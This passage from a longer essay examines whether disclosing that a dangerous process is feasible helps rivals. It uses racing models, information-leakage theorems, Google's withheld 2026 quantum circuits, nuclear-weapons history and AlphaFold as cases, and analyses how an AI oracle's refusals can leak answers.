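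Competition can also make rivals careless. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also increases when the teams know more about one another.

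Later work on such races found that this does not always hold. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams that learn about their rivals' capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. Whether disclosure is dangerous therefore depends partly on what it reveals.

Both papers deal with what teams know about their competitors, not with whether the goal is achievable. A public yes changes what teams know about both. A rival who learns privately that process X is feasible can take his time, but one who learns it from an announcement knows that others have heard it too, and has to assume that some have already started. He then has a reason to skip precautions, and so does an honest user who wants to get there before him. But a public yes also lets honest users who would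 never have learned of a private answer begin their own preparations.

### Could the rival simply have guessed?

A yes-or-no answer is easy to guess. A rival who wants to know whether process X is feasible could toss a coin and be right half the time without any oracle. It is hard to see how the oracle could be worth much more to him than the coin.

A theorem in computer security, called the "miracle" theorem because it is so general, makes this objection precise. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, consider an adversary who learns something about a secret and then chooses an action. A *gain function* gives the adversary's payoff for each action and each possible value of the secret. If no payoff is negative, the adversary's expected gain after seeing an output is at most a fixed multiple of the expected gain before.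 The multiple depends only on how the outputs depend on the secret, not on what the adversary believed or wanted.

For each possible output, some value of the secret makes that output most likely. The multiple is the sum of these highest probabilities. In Alvim and colleagues' 2014 paper, a medical test comes out positive for 90% of people with cancer and negative for 93% of people without it, so the multiple is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. For an oracle that always answers yes or no correctly, it is 1 + 1 = 2.

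A yes-or-no oracle can at most double an adversary's average gain, because he could guess its answer by tossing a coin. Half the time the guess is right, and acting on it gains him exactly as much as he would have gained with the oracle. The other half of the time he gains at least zero, because no payoff is negative. On average he therefore gains at least half as much as he would with the oracle.

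One bit can double a rival's chance of success. Suppose one of eight methods works and he can test one of them. His chance of picking the right one is one in eight. If he first asks the oracle whether the working method is among the first four, his chance rises to one in four.

If the theorem covered feasibility questions in general, the low-bandwidth design would come with a guarantee. A rival could already achieve by guessing at least half of what he could achieve after a yes. By the same reasoning, a list of 1,024 possible answers could multiply his expected gain by up to 1,024, which would be a strong reason to keep the list short.

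The theorem is correct, but it applies only when no payoff is negative, and in the standing example a rival who tries and fails loses money. If the rival's coin comes up heads, he pays 100 for an attempt that loses 60 on average. If it comes up tails, he does nothing. Guessing therefore loses him 30 on average, so he does better to ignore the coin and never try, which gains him zero. With the oracle he gains 35 on average, which is more than any multiple of zero.

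Alvim and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that negative payoffs cause mathematical problems when gains are compared by their ratio. They develop an alternative measure, the expected gain with the output minus the expected gain without it. If the gains are sums of money, this difference is what the attacker can expect to make from the leak, and they point out that he needs it to decide whether an attack is worth its cost. It is the same quantity as Howard's value of information.

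Another advantage of the difference is that adding a constant to every payoff leaves it unchanged but alters the ratio. Suppose we count the 100 in the rival's pocket as part of his gain, so that no payoff is negative and the theorem applies. Without the answer he keeps his 100, and with it he can expect 5% of 800 plus 95% of 100, or 135, so the ratio is 1.35, which is below two. If we also count 9,900 that he has in the bank, the ratio falls to 1.0035. In both cases the difference is 35 and a yes leads him to try.

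If we instead define the gain as the harm done, it is never negative, but the theorem then compares the most harm an adversary could do with and without the answer. A rival who wanted to do harm even if he lost money would already have tried at 5%, and the answer would not make him more likely to succeed. The rival in the standing example wants money. He could do harm without the answer, but he chooses not to try because he would expect to lose money. After a yes, he makes a full effort instead of none, which raises the chance of harm from zero to 4%.

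The objection does hold when attempts are cheap. If an attempt cost nothing, the rival would try at 5% and gain 40 on average. With the answer, he would try only when process X is feasible and would still gain 40 on average, so the answer would add nothing. If an attempt costs less than 40, he tries without asking, and the answer can save him money but not improve his chances. A yes changes whether he tries only if an attempt costs between 40 and 800. Above 800, he would not try even if he were certain that the process was feasible. Likewise, if searching were free, the team that searches for years would never give up, with or without a yes.

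## What happened when only feasibility was disclosed?

In the running example, a rival holds back because he doubts that process X is feasible, then starts work when the oracle says yes. To test whether real people behave this way, we need cases in which someone announced that a thing could be done but kept the method secret, and outsiders then tried to repeat it. Such cases are rare, and in nearly all of them the outsiders learned more than that the thing was feasible. The closest recent case, from the spring of 2026, concerned code-breaking with quantum computers.

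### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and web traffic, among other things. Each user has a private key, a secret number, and a public key that software computes from it. An ordinary computer cannot compute the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do so, and researchers have been working out how large it would have to be ever since.

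They do this by designing a quantum circuit, the full sequence of operations the machine would carry out, and counting the resources it needs. The machine's memory consists of *logical qubits*, error-corrected units that each take up hundreds of physical qubits. The running time depends mostly on the number of *Toffoli gates*, a resource-intensive elementary operation.

On 30 March 2026, a team mostly from Google Quantum AI reported two new circuits for breaking a 256-bit key, the size that Bitcoin uses (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design with a low gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. The team estimates that a machine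 with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the earlier estimate, but still far more qubits than any existing machine has.

The team published these figures but not the circuits, although it had previously released everything. It reasoned that owners of vulnerable systems need to know what resources an attack would require, because they may put off replacing their cryptography if they think the danger is remote, whereas only an attacker needs the circuit. The public announcement a day later, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), mentions that Google had consulted the US government and urges other teams to follow its example. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement about a year before, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*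 (2026) that he had meant to publish as usual, met resistance, and accepted a zero-knowledge proof as a compromise.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces other people that you know a secret with certain properties, without revealing anything else about it. *Longfellow ZK* (2026), a draft technical specification, credits the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a toy example. A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the sum. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets a proof that it ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

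In Google's case the secret was a circuit, and the program tested it:

1. The program read the secret circuit and published a digital fingerprint of it, so that the team could not swap it for another later.
2. It derived about 9,000 random test inputs from the circuit itself, which kept the team from choosing easy ones.
3. It ran the circuit on every input and checked the results.
4. It counted the qubits and gates, and published upper limits on both.

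The test covered only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. That step accounts for most of the computing resources the attack needs, and anyone can work out the rest from it.

This comes close to an oracle's yes, except that a sceptic can check the proof. But in mid-April, Trail of Bits announced that it had exploited bugs in Google's program to forge a proof that it had a better circuit than Google's, and the proof passed verification. Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues revised the paper on 15 April. The bugs did not affect the scientific claims, but anyone who believed the proof in the two weeks before the fix was relying on Google's reputation.

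### Reproduction in two months

On 1 June 2026, about two months after the announcement, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes published circuits of his own, along with the code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures for a single point addition:

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2^21.36 (2.7 million) |
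| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2^21.19 (2.4 million) |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2^21.00 (2.1 million) |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 2^20.83 (1.9 million) |

A full attack takes 28 of these additions, each of which needs another 3 × 2^16 gates to look up values in a table. Schrottenloher's low-qubit design therefore needs 28 × (2^21.19 + 3 × 2^16), or about 72 million gates. By the same formula, Google's needs about 81 million. His design uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about a tenth fewer gates.

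Gidney congratulated him the same day and confirmed that the key ideas were the same. The Google team had not expected its secret to last the year.

Others soon went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people, helped by AI agents, tried to reduce the qubits and gates needed for point addition. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates, so lower was better. The score fell from 10.75 billion for the starting circuit to about 1.5 billion by 26 July, half of Google's 2.99 billion. Long and colleagues call the comparison "contextual" because their contest set a slightly easier task and counted resources differently. A variant that does the same job as Google's circuit scored about 1.96 billion. Schrottenloher's design had been public for weeks by late July, so the final results reveal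 little about what people can do with a yes alone. The contest does show how many people a single announcement can draw in. Gidney mentions a point-addition challenge that people were setting up as a direct consequence of Google's paper, and Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both that paper and the contest report.

### What else the outsiders knew

Schrottenloher had much more information than a yes would have given him. Babbush and colleagues concede that the proof revealed two facts about their approach, though specialists would have guessed both. Their paper also describes the overall structure of the attack, which Schrottenloher reuses, so he only had to work out the inside of the point addition.

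The published figures were also clues. A 256-bit number occupies 256 qubits, so 1,175 qubits have room for about 4.6 such numbers. From this, the engineer at Trail of Bits calculated that the hardest step had to fit in the space of 2.59 numbers. One standard method needs 512 more qubits than are available in that step, so Google had either avoided the method or found a way around its space requirement. He could not have deduced this just from the news that someone had found a more efficient circuit.

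However, a user could also get these figures from an oracle by including them in a question for it to confirm, or by narrowing them down over about a dozen questions. A yes would still not explain how the parts of the attack work together.

The most valuable clue was in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), a Google paper about a different quantum algorithm that came out before the announcement and contained a more compact way of doing the most resource-intensive calculation. Gidney writes that anyone could expose the secret by reading the team's earlier papers and putting "two and two together", and that Schrottenloher did so. Schrottenloher credits his main idea to earlier work that had used it for polynomials, and the contestants in ECDSA.Fail built on it too.

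Shor had shown three decades earlier that a quantum computer could in principle break elliptic-curve encryption, and the estimated resources needed for quantum attacks had been falling for years. For RSA, the other widely used type of public-key encryption, the estimate fell from 20 million physical qubits in 2021 to about one million in 2025. A specialist who heard in March 2026 that elliptic curves could be broken with fewer resources than previously thought would not have been very surprised. Another group posted a preprint on a closely related calculation within days of the announcement, too soon to have been a response, so some specialists were already working on the problem.

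The timing of this one case cannot rule out that the announcement had no effect. Google's earlier paper came out in October 2025. Nobody outside the company published circuits to match the secret ones in the five months before the announcement, and somebody did within two months of it. But if the announcement had no effect and someone was bound to make the connection at a random moment in those seven or eight months, that moment would still have fallen after the announcement about a quarter of the time.

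Gidney thinks the announcement mattered for two reasons. The first is that quantum computing is a tiny field, so public interest in one of its problems could multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. The second is Wiener's, that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to let someone find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework. The story illustrates the idea well but is poor evidence for it, because Dantzig was exceptionally able and nobody tells stories about students who tried an open problem and failed.

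His two reasons are hard to separate because Google drew attention to the problem when it disclosed that it had a better answer. A company that had offered a large prize for more efficient circuits, without claiming to have any, might have attracted Schrottenloher just as quickly.

Gidney also points out that attackers can learn whom to threaten from a zero-knowledge proof, because it identifies somebody who knows the secret. An oracle's yes has the same drawback if others hear of it. A rival then knows that the oracle's owner has a machine that may be able to explain how to carry out process X, and he may find it easier to steal the explanation than to work it out. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly", because of these drawbacks and because the secrecy was so brief. His co-authors' case for secrecy depended on keeping the circuits from attackers for a useful length of time,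 but the secrecy lasted only two months.

No one could have used the circuits during those two months, because no quantum computer was big enough to run them. Schrottenloher reproduced a design, on paper and in software. His success would be a direct warning about process X if X were a purely intellectual problem, but if X also needed a factory, the history of nuclear weapons would be more relevant.

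### The bomb after August 1945

In *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the historian of science Steven Shapin (2021) writes that the destruction of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 gave away the biggest secret about the atomic bomb, "that such a thing was possible". It also revealed that the United States had done it, and that others with the same knowledge and resources could do it too. Before then, many physicists on both sides had believed that nobody could turn fission into a weapon, or that the attempt would demand too much of a country at war, and the American government had needed a good deal of persuading.

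The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Scientists who opposed secrecy had predicted that other countries might need as little as five years to build one.

This supports Wiener less than it seems to, because the Soviet project had its own scientists, an outline of the method and a good part of the design, as well as the knowledge that a bomb was feasible. The project had begun during the war. When President Truman told Stalin about a terrible new weapon two weeks before Hiroshima, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because the spy Klaus Fuchs had already informed Moscow. Fuchs also passed on a lot of information about the design. Within days of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history that covered the basic physics and the main ways of producing fissile material. It sold more than 103,000 copies by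 the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists soon had it in Russian.

Hiroshima did, however, lead Stalin to expand the Soviet bomb project. On 20 August 1945 he put it under a special committee with sweeping powers and a far larger budget. His physicists hardly needed convincing by then that a bomb was feasible, but they had not controlled the money, and a demonstration may matter most to the person who does. Yet Stalin would have had reason to spend more even if he had already been sure a bomb was feasible, because he had learned that his main rival had one and was willing to use it. An oracle's yes to "can anyone build this?" would not have told him that.

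The hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, is a more instructive case because for a while the experts thought it would not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) relies on a declassified history written in 1952 by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Within months of Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the weapon, new calculations showed that nearly every assumption behind the original design was wrong. Bethe thought those results would have made nearly every scientist give up. The Americans found a workable design in 1951 through what he called "a series of accidents".

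The spy's information had become a liability, because Fuchs had left before the new idea came up and could only have given Moscow the design that failed. A Soviet team that followed it would have reached the same discouraging results. Like the teams in the previous section's search model, it might then have given up a feasible project because no one had told it the project could work.

The first American test of a hydrogen bomb, on 1 November 1952, showed that such a weapon was feasible. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955, and Bethe agreed that he would have expected it to take about three years. But he was thinking of more than feasibility. The explosion scattered debris around the world, and Hirsch and Mathews argue that competent scientists could have found the essential idea by analysing it. They conclude that the Soviets "may well" have learned it this way, and report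 that Britain did learn it from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Soviet participants later denied having got anything useful from the American debris. If they are right, there is a stronger case that a bare yes was enough to help them, although they would have had some reason to play down foreign help. Either way, a demonstration can disclose much more than an oracle's one-word answer.

### AlphaFold 2

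In artificial intelligence, too, some results have become public before the methods behind them. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before laboratories publish their measurements. It was so far ahead of the other entries that many biologists considered the main problem solved. DeepMind did not publish the code or a full account of the method until 15 July 2021.

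By that time a group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group circulated a preprint in June 2021, less than seven months after the contest, and published the final paper on the same day DeepMind published its own.

The group had more than the scores to work from. DeepMind had outlined its approach at the contest's conference, and Minkyung Baek and her colleagues at Washington wrote that they had explored designs using related ideas. The group was already one of the strongest in the field before AlphaFold 2 appeared. Still, it had worked on the problem for many years, and it made most of this jump within half a year of learning how much accuracy was possible. It is hard to say how much of the jump came from the outline and how much from knowing that the accuracy could be reached.

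### When skill and materials are the obstacle

According to a long-standing argument, facts of any kind, including the fact that a thing is possible, are a small part of what it takes to build something difficult. Shapin explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Knowing that* covers facts, theories and drawings, which people can write down. *Knowing how* is the practical ability to make something work, and much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing the work or by working alongside someone who has done it. On this view, an oracle's yes gives a rival one more fact but no more practical ability.

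Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed American weapon designers, who said their work depended heavily on judgement and experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long each country took to develop a bomb. Most later nuclear powers took longer than the first, even though they knew from the start that a bomb would work. If explicit knowledge were the main obstacle, they should have been much faster.

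If knowing that an answer exists were half the work, as Wiener claimed, the Soviet and British bomb programmes should have finished sooner. The Manhattan Project, which started in 1942, took about three years without knowing that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union knew, and had a published history of the project and a spy, but still took four years after Hiroshima. Britain also had some of the tacit knowledge, because its own nuclear scientists had worked on the American project, but it did not test a bomb until October 1952.

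That comparison is unfair to Wiener in one way, because the Americans had the richest economy in the world and spent lavishly, while the Soviet Union and Britain were recovering from the war. If those two countries had matched the American effort, a yes might have saved them a good deal of time. But the dates do show that a lack of money, industry and experience can easily outweigh the benefit of a yes.

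Materials matter at least as much as skill. Soon after the war, many American officials thought controlling uranium would be more useful than controlling information. Wellerstein, quoted by Shapin, explains that facts and plans are easy to pass on and hide, whereas thousands of tons of ore and the plants to process it are neither. Churchill told the House of Commons that the secrets worth keeping were practical production methods, which diplomats could not send over as formulas. Congress took the opposite view in 1946 and passed a law to guard knowledge.

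Skill made a difference even in the circuit case, where nobody needed any materials. The engineer at Trail of Bits was plainly very capable, and he knew that a good circuit existed, how big it was and how to test one. But he found programming a quantum computer far harder than he had expected, and he could not get another group's published code to fit his own. His circuit passed the test only because the bugs let him break the rules of quantum computing. Schrottenloher, a specialist in quantum attacks on cryptography, had the same yes and produced a real circuit in two months.

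The best evidence about unskilled people comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to do biology laboratory work, some with help from AI models of mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference of about one person. Everyone in the trial could assume that the tasks were possible, so it did not test the effect of disclosing feasibility. But all the participants had in effect been given a yes, and more than nine in ten still failed to complete the core sequence.

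With a success rate like that, a yes would not lead the rival in the standing example to attempt process X. Even if he were certain that it was feasible, a 6% chance of carrying it out would bring him 60 on average, and the attempt would cost 100. However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, and it cannot show how much newer models would help. A rival may also hire people who already have the skill, which would put him in Schrottenloher's position.

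### When a yes matters

The cases suggest that a yes helps most when doubt or inattention is the only obstacle. Google's circuits fit this description well. The main technique was already in print, several people had the skill to use it, and a few months of one person's time were enough. The previous section's model implies that a yes adds little when an attempt takes so few resources, because a rival would try without it. But the rival has to think of trying first, and Gidney remarks that often "the hard part is just knowing to work on a problem at all". An oracle's yes to a question that no one else had thought of asking could therefore do harm even if an attempt took almost no resources.

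Knowing that a design works also helps more when people can check their progress. A circuit designer can test an idea in a simulator within minutes, and so can make hundreds of attempts and learn from each. The ECDSA.Fail contest produced more than 400 successive improvements this way. A weapons programme gets far fewer attempts, and each takes months and a great deal of money. It therefore gains much less from knowing that some design works, unless it is close to giving up, as a Soviet team with Fuchs's design might have been.

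A yes does little for people who were already convinced, like the Soviet physicists in 1945, or who lack the skill to use it, like the novices in the trial. It could be decisive for capable groups that have not persuaded whoever controls their budget, provided the sponsor believes it. Any head of state could understand from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was feasible, but very few could have checked Google's proof.

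This interpretation rests on a handful of episodes, most of which people remember because somebody succeeded. Histories are much less likely to include projects that failed despite a yes, or yeses that nobody acted on.

### What a clean test would look like

An experiment could separate effects that are mixed together in the historical cases. The organiser would need harmless problems, some solvable and some not, and would have to know which were which. Skilled volunteers would be randomly assigned to three groups. The first group would receive a problem with no comment. The second would also be told that the problem was important and that other people were interested in it. The third would be told all of this and, truthfully, whether a solution exists. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of attention, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the answer itself.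 A fourth group could also receive figures like Google's, to show how much the details add.

Some of the problems must be insoluble. If they all had solutions, the volunteers would soon realise it, and every group would know a solution existed, whether or not it had been told.

Chess would be an inexpensive way to start testing whether knowing that a solution exists helps people find it. People solving a published puzzle know that there is a winning move, which they wouldn't know if they reached the same position in a game. An experimenter could show players some positions with a winning move and some without, tell half of the players which kind they were looking at, and record how long they searched and what they found. If 40% of uninformed players and 50% of informed players found the win, the experimenter would need roughly 390 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting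 the difference at the usual significance level.

However, the chess experiment would show only whether a yes keeps people searching, not whether it gets them to start, because the players are already at the board and lose only a few minutes by looking for something that isn't there. Testing whether a yes gets people to start would require volunteers to choose among several problems and spend money or weeks of work on their attempts. Mathematics and circuit design would suit this better, because a program can check the results and a zero-knowledge proof can make the yes believable without revealing the method. Copies of a single AI agent would make perfectly matched groups and could repeat the experiment thousands of times, but their persistence might be a poor predictor of that of a laboratory that has to pay its staff.

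## Does refusing feasibility questions work?

The simplest remedy is for the oracle to refuse dangerous feasibility questions, but people can learn from a refusal. How much they learn depends on how the oracle's keepers decide which questions to refuse.

### When a refusal means yes

Suppose the keepers want to suppress only the dangerous answer. The oracle says no if process X is infeasible, since that helps nobody do harm, and refuses to answer if X is feasible. Anyone who knows or guesses this policy can read a refusal as a yes.

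The keepers could blur the signal by making the oracle refuse some harmless questions too. Let r be the share of true noes that it refuses. In the standing example everyone starts out at 5%, so Bayes' rule gives

P(feasible | refusal) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95r).

If r is 10%, a refusal raises the rival's probability from 5% to about 34%. His action threshold is 12.5%, so he makes the attempt. To keep him from going above 12.5%, the oracle has to refuse about 37% of the noes. It then refuses 40% of the time overall, says no the other 60%, and never says yes. (The honest user, with her threshold of 10%, would still get a little use out of such a refusal.)

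The 37% figure applies only to this rival. If he had started at 12% instead of 5%, the oracle would have to refuse about 95% of the noes. If he had started at 5% but an attempt cost him 48 instead of 100, his threshold would be 6% and the oracle would have to refuse about 82%. The keepers rarely know what a rival believes or what an attempt would cost him. To be safe against the most hopeful rival, they would have to refuse nearly every no, so they might as well refuse them all.

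The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose for harmful answers could reveal answers in the same way. If it judges the actual answer, it blocks a dangerous yes but lets a harmless no through, so users can infer from a refusal that the answer was yes.

### How people read silence

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that silence can be as informative as speech. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains why. The firm with the most favourable information discloses it. The audience concludes that a silent firm does not have the most favourable information, so the firm with the second most favourable information discloses too, and so on. Eventually only the firm with the worst news has no reason to disclose, so the audience knows that a silent firm has the worst news.

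Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for this result: the firm always has the information and the market knows it does, and disclosure costs nothing. The firm must also be able to prove what it says. Oracle keepers who want to discourage rivals can easily meet all three conditions. A no is good news for them, they can announce it for free, and people who trust the oracle will believe it, so if they stay silent, the answer is probably yes.

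Real people are worse at this inference than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it, so silence means 1. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did reveal it, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. That was the better choice for them, because receivers tended to guess too high after a silence.

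Over 45 rounds, receivers became sceptical enough only in the version where they learned the true number after every round. General statistics on how often senders had stayed silent did not fully correct them.

A leaky refusal policy might therefore do less damage at first than Bayes' rule suggests. Relying on this would be unwise, because a rival with 1,000 at stake has more reason to think hard about a refusal than someone playing for small sums in a laboratory. He also gets the kind of feedback that worked in the experiment whenever he learns the truth about a refused question.

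A safer approach is to break the first of Duke's conditions. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that sellers may avoid testing their own products because a seller who has no results can't be suspected of hiding them. An oracle's keepers can do the same by refusing a question before the oracle works on it.

### Deciding from the question alone

Computer scientists who protect confidential databases arrived at the same rule, and *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) made it precise. In the paper, people query a database, and a program called an auditor refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose a secret value.

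Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives students an example of Nissim's in which a refusal reveals secret data. A database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor refuses any query whose answer would let the user work out one of them. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. Three numbers that add up to 15 have a maximum of at least 5, and it is exactly 5 only if all three are 5. If the maximum were larger, the user could not have worked out any particular number from it, so the auditor would have answered. The user can therefore tell from the refusal that all three numbers are 5.

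An auditor is *simulatable* if somebody who knew only the questions and the previous answers could reproduce all its decisions. Such an auditor would refuse to give the maximum whatever the numbers were, because three fives are possible. This would deny the user a harmless answer if the numbers were 1, 5 and 9, but the refusal would reveal nothing about the numbers.

The oracle's keepers can use the same test and refuse every question about whether anyone can carry out process X, without looking at the answer. A refusal is then equally likely whether or not X is feasible, so the rival still puts the chance that X is feasible at 5%.

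Another of Nissim's examples shows why the keepers must account for what their refusals reveal. Three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so a user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. The auditor had checked this answer only against its earlier answers and had not accounted for its refusal.

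Governments follow the simulatable rule when they "neither confirm nor deny". For decades the US Navy gave this reply to anyone who asked whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, including when the ship had none. If it had truthfully denied that one ship carried them, people would have taken its silence about the next as an admission. Jin and colleagues describe a similar motive in companies, which may hold back good news today because sharing it would make a later silence harder to explain.

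Refusing to answer has a drawback. In 1985 New Zealand, which did not want nuclear weapons in its ports, turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan because the United States would not say whether the ship carried any.

### Questions that reveal feasibility without asking about it

To decide whether to refuse a question without seeing its answer, the keepers have to recognise which questions are dangerous. Many questions never mention feasibility, but their answers still reveal it. For example, a cost estimate for process X is only possible if X is feasible, and a forecast that many factories will use X by 2040 also implies that X is feasible.

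Rankings can also reveal whether a process is feasible. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that an oracle could usefully pick the research project most likely to succeed. Suppose a foundation submits a list of ten projects. Nine have a 30% chance of success each. The tenth is an attempt at process X, which has an 80% chance if X is feasible and none if it is not. An oracle that knows whether X is feasible will pick the tenth project only if X is feasible. The foundation only wanted to spend its money well, but anyone who sees the oracle pick that project learns that X is feasible.

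Armstrong and O'Rourke give a test for good questions. The answer should not depend on whether people know it, or at least the best item on the list should still be the best after the oracle has named it. The test excludes self-fulfilling answers, as they intended. But "is process X feasible?" passes it, because the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone reads it.

Database researchers have met the same difficulty. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* studies systems that withhold only the sensitive entries in a database, and points out that users can often infer those entries from others that depend on them. If an employer hides salaries but shows everyone's grade and length of service, and the pay scale is public, users can largely work out the salaries. To protect them, the employer must also hide some entries that would be harmless on their own. The employer can at least write down how pay depends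 on grade, whereas nobody could write down every fact from which the feasibility of process X follows.

Even experts miss such connections in their own field. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes two papers from the early summer of 1940, when some American physicists were trying to keep nuclear fission research out of the journals. Louis Turner of Princeton had predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, later called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Weart remarks that Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Turner agreed to delay his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first and most essential step of the process Turner predicted. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had published without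 seeing what these had to do with fission.

The keepers can reduce the problem by reviewing the possible answers before the oracle chooses one. In the foundation's case, they could strike process X off the list and let the oracle rank the other nine projects, which would still be useful. The decision is simulatable because they would strike X off whether or not it was feasible. But somebody has to notice that the tenth project is an attempt at process X.

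### The graphite results

In 1939 and 1940, physicists were in much the same position as the people who control an AI oracle. They had learned, or were about to learn, whether a chain reaction was feasible, and some of them wanted to keep the answer from Germany.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, made the first attempt in the spring of 1939, when he and his friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to share their fission results privately and delay printing them. Leading British and American physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not, partly because a news report had wrongly convinced it that the main facts were already public in America. On 22 April the team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look like a real possibility.

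According to Weart, this publication led directly to officially supported research in Britain and Germany. Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry about it, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Because the programmes followed so quickly, this case is better evidence than most in the previous section that news of feasibility starts people working. It also shows that refusing does nothing if someone else answers. If two companies have equally good oracles, the rival needs a yes from only one of them.

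The second attempt went better. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a cheap form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In effect they had a yes to the question "can anyone build a reactor with graphite?" Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi thought this absurd, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret, and he did.

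But in January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concludes that if Columbia had published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed."

More recent work makes this look less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Neutron absorption is measured in millibarns, and lower is better for a moderator. A German theorist had calculated that carbon could work up to 7.8 millibarns. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German graphite, but the corrected figure is 7.7, barely inside the limit. The corrected figure for the graphite the Americans made for their first reactor is 4.1.

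Bothe's graphite was bad mainly because it contained a lot of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Germans learned this within months from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the boron but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany was desperately short of the coke from which manufacturers make graphite, and steelmakers needed the coke it had. The Americans happened to find an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and they gave the work the highest priority in the war economy.

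Park and colleagues think the secret figure itself, Anderson and Fermi's 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, was almost certainly a mistake, because a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. In Germany, Werner Heisenberg had coincidentally predicted 3.0 too. If the Germans had read the figure in a journal, they might have suspected the boron sooner and considered graphite for longer, though they would still have lacked the material to make it.

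Physicists withheld confirmation that a bomb was possible from the Germans, who badly wanted it, but this may have achieved little. A lack of materials would probably have stopped the Germans anyway, much as it slowed other countries that knew a bomb was possible.

### The missing papers

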